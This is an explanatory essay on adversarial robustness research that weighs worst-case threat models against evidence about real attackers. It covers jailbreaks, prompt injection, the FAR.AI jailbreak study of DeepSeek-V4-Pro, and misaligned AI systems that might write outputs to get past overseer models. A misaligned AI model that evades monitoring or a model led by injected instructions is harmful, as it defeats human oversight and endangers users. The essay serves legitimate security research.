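# Worst-case adversarial robustness research as preparation for capable future attackers

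## What worst-case robustness research assumes about attackers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and of what might stop them. Its central measure is worst-case robustness, which is how well a system performs on the most damaging input available to an attacker, rather than on average. Researchers usually assume a strong attacker who knows the defence and has ample computing power or many chances to query the system. Practitioners, who build, run or secure these systems in companies and public bodies, tend to report weaker attackers. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than the kinds that dominate the literature. *Ares* (2022), a paper on simulated contests between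 attackers and defenders, repeats a remark from an earlier survey of organisations that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

Supporters of worst-case research often accept all this but argue that strong attackers are coming: states, AI systems that search for attacks automatically, and misaligned AI systems that work against their own safeguards. Defences take time to develop, so they think the work should start before these attackers arrive. Whether this argument succeeds depends a good deal on what "strong" means. The assumptions about attackers are clearest in image classification.

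### Average case and worst case

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers under attack, lists one that sorts small photographs into ten categories and had only ordinary training. It labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, which is its average-case performance. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can shift every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, a change that people can barely see. For essentially every picture the classifier had right, some change this small makes it wrong. The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

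Random damage does far less harm than an attacker. On a companion RobustBench list, which uses images with random damage such as added noise, the ordinarily trained classifier still scores 73.46%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts this as average-case testing too, because no attacker picks the damage. It also notes that the random damage, unlike the attacker's changes, is visible. The drop from 73% to zero therefore comes from the attacker choosing the changes well, since the random changes are if anything cruder and larger.

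Random testing is also a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while someone deliberately searching for it may find it in minutes.

### The attacker inside the formula

Ordinary training adjusts a model so that its average error is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker into that recipe, and their version became the standard one:

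$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each input x, such as an image stored as a list of colour values, has a correct label y, and D is the population these pairs are drawn from. 𝔼 is the average over that population. L is the loss, a score that rises as the model does worse on the correct label. The attacker adds δ to the image, ‖δ‖ is the size of that addition, and ε is the largest size allowed. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single colour value, and under that measure the limit in the example above is ε = 8/255.

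Without the inner maximum, this formula describes ordinary training. The maximum represents an attacker who picks, for each image, the permitted change δ that hurts the model most. Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the attacker chooses δ after θ is set and with full knowledge of θ. The formula therefore assumes a strong attacker, whoever that might be, limited by ε but not by time, money or queries. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose 1945 work on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk was not about computer security.

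Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, calculates which way to move each colour value to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, brings the result back inside the limit if necessary, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack on the training images and then adjusts θ on the attacked versions. The network that Mądry and colleagues used for their ten-category test reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. In April 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard had 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images and 73.71% under attack.

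Every attack only approximates the worst case, so a measured robustness score is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which affects users even when nobody is attacking. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design and found average accuracy losses of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test images and the attack limit.

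### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

The formula describes one attacker for one task. The general tool is a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking the defence.

Attackers' goals vary more than the formula suggests. Some attackers are satisfied with any mistake, while others need a particular wrong answer. A malware writer, for example, only cares about getting a detector to pass the program as harmless. Attackers also differ in what they can change. A limit on visible change makes sense for photographs, but a malware writer can rewrite an entire file as long as it still does its damage.

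Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge divide mainly into white-box access, where the attacker can read the model's weights, and black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the system returns only an answer or also the probabilities behind it, which let an attacker see whether a failed attempt came close.

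Even in the black-box case, Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume that the defence method will stay secret. They take this principle from cryptography. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher, the second of which was that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern reading that security must depend only on the choice of key, with everything else treated as public knowledge. The principle is practical because an army can change a key more easily than it can change the design of all its equipment.

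Machine-learning researchers still allow the defender a small secret. Carlini and colleagues accept one if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh for every input qualify, but a fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A model's weights also seem a poor secret by this standard, since replacing them means training again. Most researchers, however, use white-box testing, which gives the attacker the weights, for a simpler reason. As Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*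 (2018) sets a lower minimum, which is that the attacker should know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it.

This borrowing from cryptography is looser than it appears. Kerckhoffs's second requirement covers what the enemy knows, not the enemy's resources, but Nasr and colleagues cite him for both. They give their attacker large computing resources because they want to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Cryptographers can assume such an attacker because breaking a good cipher takes more computation than anyone has. Defences in machine learning have no such margin. Nasr and colleagues' example of a barrier that should not count is one that a cluster of graphics processors overcomes in 24 hours.

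A company worried about petty fraud might be very happy with that barrier. Evtimov and colleagues argue that perfect security is usually impossible, so a defender should aim to make attacks cost more than they bring in. Much of the disagreement between researchers and practitioners is about whether to ask if a defence can be broken at all or how much it costs to break. Stronger future attackers matter to this argument because they would make breakable defences cheaper to break, which would bring the answers to the two questions closer together.

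An adaptive attack uses knowledge of a defence and is designed specifically to defeat it. One defence replaced a component inside the network with another whose output jumps abruptly, so that the gradients, the slopes an attacker follows to increase the model's error, were no longer useful. RobustBench's standard set of attacks left this model with 18.50% accuracy. Thirty restarts of a search that needs no gradients helped bring it down to 7.40%, so much of the model's apparent robustness had come from the difficulty of measuring it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, although the attacks were not always done well.

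### What language models changed

Researchers still use most of this vocabulary for large language models, but not the formula. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the limit ε no longer applies. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog does not fool an image classifier, so image researchers had to require that the altered picture stay close to the original. A chatbot's developer wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input, so there is no original to stay close to, and the attacker may write anything, at any length.

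The loss L is not well defined for chatbots either, because no formula measures how harmful a paragraph is. Researchers mostly use another language model to judge harm. Rando and colleagues note that many of these automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its goal, is therefore less reliable for a chatbot than for an image classifier, and rates from different papers may not be comparable.

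Two kinds of attack dominate the new setting. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. The user is then the victim, since an assistant with access to their files might leak or delete them. Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking because a tester can check whether the assistant took a forbidden action, such as sending an email.

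Researchers have also given attackers new powers. A white-box attacker on an image classifier could read the weights but not alter them, because an attacker who could alter them could just retrain the classifier to fail. Some work on language models defends against attackers who do retrain the model until it gives them what they want. Language models are harder to attack in another respect. Text is made of discrete units, so an attacker can't change it very slightly and measure the effect on the loss, as they could with a pixel's colour value. As of 2025, both Rando and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people still outdid automated methods. Schwinn and colleagues note that an image attacker with no limit on changes always succeeded, which gave researchers a way to check their tests, whereas automated attacks on language models could fail even without a limit.

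Rando and colleagues conclude that the problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate. They also record the opposite view, that small perturbations were always a stand-in for realistic attacks, which the field has now begun to study. Both views seem right. Jailbreaks and prompt injections look much more like what an actual attacker would try, but researchers can't measure robustness to them as well. Researchers who prepare for future attackers have to decide how to trade realism against good measurement.

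### Three attackers and three questions

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to study robustness that do not depend on an attacker: finding rare failures that random testing would miss, and measuring how far machine perception falls short of human perception. The argument about preparing for future attackers applies only to work that claims a security purpose. For that work, Carlini and colleagues ask in their checklist that the threat model realistically describe some adversary.

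Three candidates might fill the role:

- **States.** An intelligence service has money, staff and patience, and if it steals a model's weights it turns black-box access into white-box access.
- **Automated attackers.** These are AI systems that search for attacks on other AI systems with little human help. If they work well and cheaply, the strong attacker's budget passes to people with no particular skill.
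- **Misaligned AI systems.** Such a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It could attack from the inside, by writing outputs that get past an overseer model, meaning a model that scores, checks or monitors another model's behaviour.

The argument holds only if at least one of these attackers will appear, would use the kinds of attacks researchers study, and can be countered with the help of present research. Meeting one of these conditions does little to ensure the next. A state may have every resource the formula assumes and still prefer to bribe an employee or steal a password. An automated attacker may search constantly for jailbreaks, while a decade of research on tiny changes to photographs does nothing to protect its victims.

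The last question is how much research on today's systems will still help with the systems in use when the attacker arrives. The move from image classifiers to language models has been one test of this, with mixed results. Defences for language models need to be tested against adaptive attacks as much as defences for classifiers did, though Nasr and colleagues complain that most people who design them have neglected this. The formal guarantees carried over less well. They relied on a bounded set of changes to the input and a precise definition of error, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of building language-model defences on comparable foundations.

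## The case that research studies attackers who rarely appear

Sceptics of worst-case research agree that machine-learning systems are easy to fool, but argue that real attackers use much simpler methods than those in academic papers, or bypass the model altogether. In their view, a defence against the strongest attacker protects a company from somebody it is unlikely to meet. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known version of this case. The idea for the paper arose shortly after a July 2022 research seminar where attendees from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". Four of its six authors worked for companies, including Meta and the Norton Research Group.

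### The search for gradient attacks

An attacker normally needs the model's weights, or a good copy of the model, to compute the gradients used in attacks such as projected gradient descent. The use of gradients in a real attack would therefore be a clear sign of the kind of attacker that researchers assume. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

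An empty search is weak evidence on its own. The database depends on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it, and a company that sees its model make a mistake has little reason to suspect a gradient-based attack. The search also predates the attacks on deployed language-model systems recorded since 2025.

The paper's second source was better. A well-known cybersecurity company provided data from its working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to sort. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks that phishers have known for decades and that still worked against a modern deep-learning system.

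That evidence comes from a system under daily attack, but the 9,000 cases were the ones the detector had difficulty classifying. A page that fooled it completely would have passed as harmless and been left out of the sample. A skilled attacker using gradients would aim to produce such a page.

The third piece of evidence is the design of Facebook's spam filter, which shows that an academic attack usually covers little of a real system. A spammer has to get past several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Deep learning, the target of most academic attacks, is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. A black-box attacker needs quick, clear feedback on each attempt, but the filter responds after a delay, and its response combines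 the judgements of several layers.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their expertise in phishing. The winning team was the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, so the query count left out much of the time people spent on each attack. Of 88 academic papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave any cost in money and none counted human effort. But a contest that penalises queries favours people who guess well, so it is weaker evidence about an attacker who can make a million automated attempts.

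"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" concludes that researchers should model attacks on whole systems and count what those attacks cost. It also argues that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are valuable, because such attackers are more common. This position conflicts with the rule, borrowed from cryptography, that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. The conference talk on the paper was more cautious than the title, closing with the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)."

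Others have since repeated the claim in particular fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect intruders in computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that any intruder has used gradients. It adds that outsiders cannot see a detector's gradients or query it freely, and that its input measurements are too closely linked for an attacker to change one at will. These are good reasons to expect few gradient attacks on networks, but they are not new observations of what intruders do.

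*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) counters that an attacker without gradients can make random changes to a file, keep the one that works best and repeat. Researchers run much the same search, but they save effort by using gradients to find the parts of the file that matter most. If this is right, the slogan about gradients proves less than it seems to, because attackers could search systematically without computing gradients, and the worst-case assumption is about systematic search.

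### What outsiders can reach

Another way to test the assumption is to ask how much access an attacker would have. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023. The researchers recruited participants through social media, professional groups and personal contacts, mostly in Europe and North America, and just over half had models in production. The anonymous survey's main questions asked whether outsiders could see a system's training data, send it inputs, see its outputs or obtain its weights, rather than asking for opinions about threats. The researchers then compared the answers with the access that six commonly studied attacks require.

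White-box evasion, in which an attacker who has the weights uses adversarial examples, was possible for 4.1% of participants' systems, and black-box evasion for 34.6%. Both percentages include participants who skipped a question, so the shares among those who answered are somewhat higher. A quarter of participants gave outsiders no access at all.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allowed with the number that published black-box evasion attacks needed:

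| Queries an outsider can send | Participants' systems | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks fall in the query range that practitioners reported least often, apart from the range above 100,000. The paper concludes that researchers assume attackers can make too many queries, and that they should aim for attacks that need fewer than 100. However, an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. About 24% of the systems allowed at least 1,000 queries, which would be enough for ten of the 11 attacks.

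The survey does not show whether attacks are rare or merely go unnoticed. It asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice one, but the answers formed a bell curve around 50, and the researchers judged that they carried too little information to analyse. This is a problem for the sceptics, whose case depends on what practitioners have seen.

The findings of Grosse and colleagues do not make the research irrelevant, because the conditions for all six attacks existed somewhere in their sample. These attacks included poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, and model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Grosse and colleagues also warn that the real threat may be higher, since practitioners can report only the routes into a system that they know about. They found no correlation between the access a company gave outsiders and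 its staff's knowledge of security, though one would expect some if companies kept their models closed mainly to protect against attacks. The companies may have had no business reason to open their models, in which case the protection could disappear when the business changes.

This has probably changed since the survey, which predates AI agents that read web pages and emails and act on what they find. The survey excluded people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT, and its six attacks do not include jailbreaks or prompt injections. A company that puts a chatbot on its website gives the public query access, and an agent that reads email accepts input from anyone who knows the address. The 34.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to these systems, although the 4.1% figure may still be about right for companies that rent a closed model and never hold its weights.

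More recent studies of practitioners are smaller and do not repeat these measurements. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed professionals about attacks on machine learning and found that those with a security background worried more, while a machine learning background made no statistically significant difference. The survey had only 12 participants, some recruited at a cybersecurity conference, so this is weak evidence. If the finding is right, the low concern that sceptics cite may partly reflect which practitioners were surveyed.

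*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports interviews with staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intruders. The interviewers brought up five risks of language models because they thought security experts might not have them in mind. Practitioners know a lot about the attacks they deal with, but if they don't mention a newer kind, that is not good evidence that it is unimportant.

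### Why feasible attacks often do not happen

Attacks may be rare because most possible attacks are unprofitable. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue this about internet crime in general in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*. If criminals always found the weakest point in everyone's security, most internet users would suffer harm every year, but most appear not to. Their explanation is that someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. A dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would bring in.

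Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that an attacker's average gain, counting failed attempts, has to exceed the average cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Finding victims can be the hardest part. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Such signs are rare, so most good targets escape attack.

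Turning access into money is also difficult. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs helpers to send the money on in a way that can't be reversed, and each helper is useful only once or twice. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

Herley separates attacks that take hardly any more effort as the number of victims grows, such as phishing emails, from attacks that need fresh work for each victim. He argues that everyone has to defend against the first kind, and he looks for attacks to ignore among the second. An adversarial example that somebody has to craft for one company's model would seem to belong to the second kind.

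Herley's argument is the sceptics' best explanation for why an attack can work in a laboratory for years and never turn up in practice, but it has two limits that matter for future attackers. Herley applies it only to people who want money. An intruder who wants documents, or wants to cause damage, may have succeeded as soon as they get in, and does not need to make a profit on average. The argument also depends on current prices, because an attack that requires an hour of skilled work per victim is unprofitable only while that work is expensive.

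### When a robust model pays for itself

Defences have to pay for themselves as well. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare what errors cost a company with an ordinary model and with a robust one. The ordinary model has accuracy A, and the robust model gives up z of that accuracy. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. The two models cost the same when

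$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side represents the ordinary model, which makes its usual errors on honest inputs and gets every attack wrong. The right side represents the robust model, which makes more errors on honest inputs but has no higher error rate on attacks. Both assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, since some attacks on ordinary models fail and robust models are usually less accurate under attack than on honest inputs.

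The ordinary errors on the left also appear on the right, so they cancel. If we write c for cₐ/cₙ, the number of times more an attack error costs than an ordinary one, and collect the terms that contain z, we get the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z_{\max} = \frac{c\,p\,A}{(1-p) + c\,p}$$

When the two kinds of error are equally harmful, c is 1 and the limit is pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points, which keeps its accuracy above 94.05%. Bunzel measured average losses of between 3.5 and 17.5 points for image classifiers. By this standard, most companies should not use a robust model, even before counting the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues estimate takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

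The assumption of equal costs does most of the work here, and Raff and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court may order repayment. A fraudster moves the money abroad. They think that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude in such cases, which could make a robust model worthwhile. The formula shows how quickly the advice changes, with A still at 95%:

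| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary one | Largest accuracy loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 10 | 8.7 points |
| 1% | 100 | 48 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.01 points |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.94 points |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 48 points |

The 48 points show that lost accuracy is no longer a serious objection, but they are not a design target, because nobody would run a fraud filter that is right less than half the time. If attacks make up 1% of inputs, a loss of 3.5 points is justified once an error on an attack does only about four times as much harm as an ordinary error, and a loss of 17.5 points once it does about 22 times as much.

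When attacks are rare, the limit depends almost entirely on c multiplied by p. Attacks on one input in 10,000 justify as much robustness as attacks on one in 100 if each of the rarer attacks does 100 times the damage. Raff and colleagues next sort attacks by how realistic they are. They judge the share of white-box attacks to be close to zero and conclude that the risk is also close to zero, even for attacks that could do great damage. That conclusion does not follow without an estimate of how close to zero the share is and how large the damage could be. The entries in their table are, as they say, their own judgement.

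Those who make this case expect few white-box attacks because an attacker who knows everything about a company's systems usually has an easier way to do harm. Somebody who wanted to change a patient's cancer diagnosis could craft a misleading scan, but editing the medical record would be far less work. Malware writers can hide their programs from antivirus software with standard packing tools, without machine learning.

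Raff and colleagues also think a company can often make attacks rarer for less than a robust model would cost. It can require a credit card to sign up, retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working, or check a random sample of predictions by hand. In one of their eight case studies, thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese government tax office's face-recognition check and took $77 million. Requiring people to register in person would have helped, as might a better classifier.

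Robust models are the best choice in two situations. One is after a breach, when attackers may already have a company's data or model. The other is when customers hold the product themselves and can take it apart. In 2019, for instance, researchers showed they could get malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by studying the software on their own machine. Raff and colleagues see robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies.

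### From a buyer's decision to a researcher's

All of this advice is for a company choosing between existing models. The company takes the accuracy loss z as given, but researchers might reduce it. If robust models lost half a point of accuracy and cost little extra to train, the equal-cost example would favor buying one, even with the same attackers. The company can also wait until attacks become more frequent and then buy a robust model, if somebody has developed a good one by then. A company's reasons for not buying a robust model today are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone should be working on one.

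Raff and colleagues argue that as firms fix their ordinary security problems, attacks on the model itself will eventually become the easiest route, so robustness belongs in a long-term plan. They consider it already a primary concern for governments, which face other states as attackers, and for banks and companies that supply models to others. They also defend attack research as a scientific way to find out what models learn, though the version published in 2025 adds that this work is "not, by definition, fertile ground" for improving real systems. They want researchers who claim practical benefits to use more realistic threat models, which is a narrower demand than their title might suggest.

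The model also includes only the company's own costs. A lender pays for its own bad loans, so its estimate of c includes most of the damage. If a chatbot helps somebody build a weapon, the harm falls on strangers, and the developer may bear very little of it. The developer could then calculate that weak safeguards are best for itself, even if society as a whole would be much better off with strong ones.

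### Weak attackers who succeed

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a May 2026 study from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading model whose weights anyone can download, on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks that require no expertise in machine learning succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain. Preparing them took roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest to prepare was a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked without any changes. The jailbroken model was almost as capable as before at biology, chemistry and coding.

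This result supports much of what the sceptics say. The attackers needed neither gradients nor a large budget. A developer whose model can be broken by a public jailbreak has more urgent problems to fix than its resistance to an optimal attack. But researchers ran the test, so it is evidence of what low-skill attackers could do, but not of how many are doing it.

It fits less well with the idea that companies can put off the problem. In Herley's terms, a jailbreak that works unchanged for every request is the low-effort, repeatable kind of attack that nobody should ignore. Open weights also give everyone white-box access, which very few of the systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey did. Struppek and colleagues point out that developers cannot patch copies already downloaded, so retraining every few months does not help.

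In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that its attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. As long as some capable models are this cheap to break, an attacker looking for the easiest route has little reason to develop a stronger attack on the others. Attackers would have more reason to do so if the better-protected models could do something valuable that the less protected ones could not.

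## The case for studying the strongest attacker before it arrives

The sceptics rely mostly on the record of past attacks. Defenders of worst-case research give four reasons to look beyond it: the record is a biased sample; a system that withstands a determined attacker will also withstand chance failures; defences take too long to find to wait until strong attackers appear; and only a strong attack can show whether a defence works. The arguments about chance failures and testing would hold even if no strong attacker ever came.

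### Different reasons for assuming the worst

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris complains in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people who assume the worst often conflate several reasons for doing so. One reason is that an opponent is searching for the worst outcome and will pick a harmful action even if most of the available actions are harmless. Another is that most of the possible outcomes are bad, so even a blind process would probably produce one. Shlegeris's example of a blind process is the procedure that trains a model. The procedure doesn't search for dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it could produce. If half of those models were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. Closing off half the routes to disaster achieves very little against an opponent, however, because the opponent will take one of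 the others.

Other reasons concern where to direct effort. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message. This is rarely true, but a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. Shlegeris also suggests working on the situations where effort makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of success, P, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research progress catches up with the difficulty of the problem. A little extra progress then raises P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore concentrate on situations that are worse than they expect. Finally, a project may have a hundred unlikely ways to fail that are still worth preventing, and people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

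These reasons lead to different answers when a critic calls an attack far-fetched. Someone who faces an opponent can agree that the attack is strange but reply that the opponent will look for strange attacks. The critic then has to show that there is no such opponent, or that the attack is too hard to find. A researcher who reasons like a cryptographer can admit that the attack is improbable and still assume it for the sake of a general solution, but this only helps if a general solution exists. One commenter on Shlegeris's post, who wrote a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, expects most such assumptions to make the problem impossible.

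Researchers can assume a strong attacker simply as a research method, which people can judge by whether it produces useful results. Predicting that strong attackers are coming, however, requires evidence about attackers.

### Past attacks as a biased sample

Attackers have no reason to use complicated methods while simple ones work. Some attacks also go unnoticed, and Grosse and colleagues could learn almost nothing from practitioners about how many do. If better defences push attackers towards stronger methods, today's incidents mainly reflect today's defences and are a poor guide to how attackers would target a system that resisted the simple methods.

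*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, takes this view of computer security in general. It reports that since the 1990s, viruses and internet scams have become more varied and sophisticated in response to more complex defences. Automatic tools have also let people with little skill use these methods. Phishing kits, for example, break into legitimate websites and hide phishing pages there.

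The main example is spam. Early spammers misspelled suspicious words and added harmless ones to get past text filters. In 2005 they began putting the message inside an image, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded by keeping signatures of known spam images and using software to extract text from pictures. Spammers then covered their images with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to block bots. Defenders trained new filters on the visual features of spam images, and the volume of image spam later declined.

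The argument can be tested, though a critic can object that it would excuse any threat model. If nobody has seen a certain attack, supporters of the argument can always reply that attackers don't need it yet or that nobody noticed it. But the argument predicts that attacks should become more sophisticated where defences improve and stay simple where they don't. If a valuable, well-defended system attracted only simple, failing attacks for years, that would be evidence against the argument.

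The spam case fits this prediction, but it is nearly twenty years old and gives less support to the attacker models used in research papers. In Biggio and Roli's account, spammers responded to better text filters by moving the text somewhere the filters couldn't read it, rather than by searching for the best possible wording. A threat model about changes to words would have missed this. Attackers who want money may also give up when a method stops being profitable, as Herley would expect. The prediction therefore applies best to attackers who want something badly enough to invest in a stronger method.

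### From deliberate failures to accidental ones

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gives a reason to study worst-case robustness that applies even if no attacker ever arrives. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to people who work on AI alignment, he says that if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't cause it either, because an adversary could have caused any failure that chance could.

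Carlini and colleagues also list finding rare failures as a reason to study robustness, and they think the reason for a study should determine the test. Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders can test it against attackers who have no access to the model, but someone worried about rare failures in a self-driving car's vision needs to know its worst case. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many attackers have a financial reason to make cars crash, so the car is a good example for the argument about accidents.

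The mathematics is simple. Let f(x) be how well the system performs on input x, and let S be the set of inputs that the adversary may choose from. For any distribution D that produces only inputs in S,

$$\min_{x\in S} f(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

An average cannot be lower than the lowest value that goes into it, so a system that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average. Real inputs may fall outside S, however, and the adversary may have missed some failures inside it. If the adversary searched S and found no failures, the most we can say is that

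$$P(\text{failure})\;\le\;P(x\notin S)\;+\;P(x\in S \text{ and the search missed a failure at } x)$$

In the usual image tests, the set S contains only pictures very close to the test photographs, so it excludes a foggy version of the same scene. Carlini and colleagues accept that a model that resists small changes may not resist more realistic threats, but they are almost certain that a model that fails against small changes will also fail against realistic ones. A mathematical proof of robustness normally covers only images close to particular test images. To apply it to new images, a company has to make the usual statistical assumption that they resemble the test images.

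The other condition is a thorough search. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) tested a deliberate search on AI systems that controlled a simulated humanoid and a simulated car. These systems failed so rarely that random testing could miss their failures entirely, and a search had little to go on. The researchers therefore first learned which situations made related but less robust systems fail, and concentrated their tests there. They found catastrophic failures and estimated how often they occurred in minutes to hours rather than days. The method also corrects for its choice of hard cases, so its estimate of the failure rate is unbiased. However, it depends on stronger systems failing in roughly the same situations as weaker ones, and an entirely new kind of failure might take much longer to find.

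An attacker can send a language model any text, so S, the set of allowed attacks, leaves out very little. But Rando and colleagues note that defenders can't automatically search such a large space for strong adaptive attacks. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to do this for a language model. A failed attack on a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence that the chatbot won't fail by chance.

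The argument also applies only to systems that pass the test. The ordinarily trained classifier on RobustBench fails completely under attack but still gets most randomly damaged images right, so its worst-case performance is almost useless for predicting how it copes with accidents. The argument is a good reason to try to build systems that withstand determined attackers, but it does little to help a company judge the systems it already has.

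### Starting before the need is visible

Some defences may take longer to develop than attackers take to arrive. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda that includes robustness among its four main problems, argues that starting early allows "more prudent design and more rigorous testing". Biggio and Roli want designers to simulate likely attacks, devise countermeasures where necessary and repeat the process before releasing a system. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) claims a smaller benefit, that anticipating attacks slows the race between attackers and designers by making attackers spend more time, skill and money on each step.

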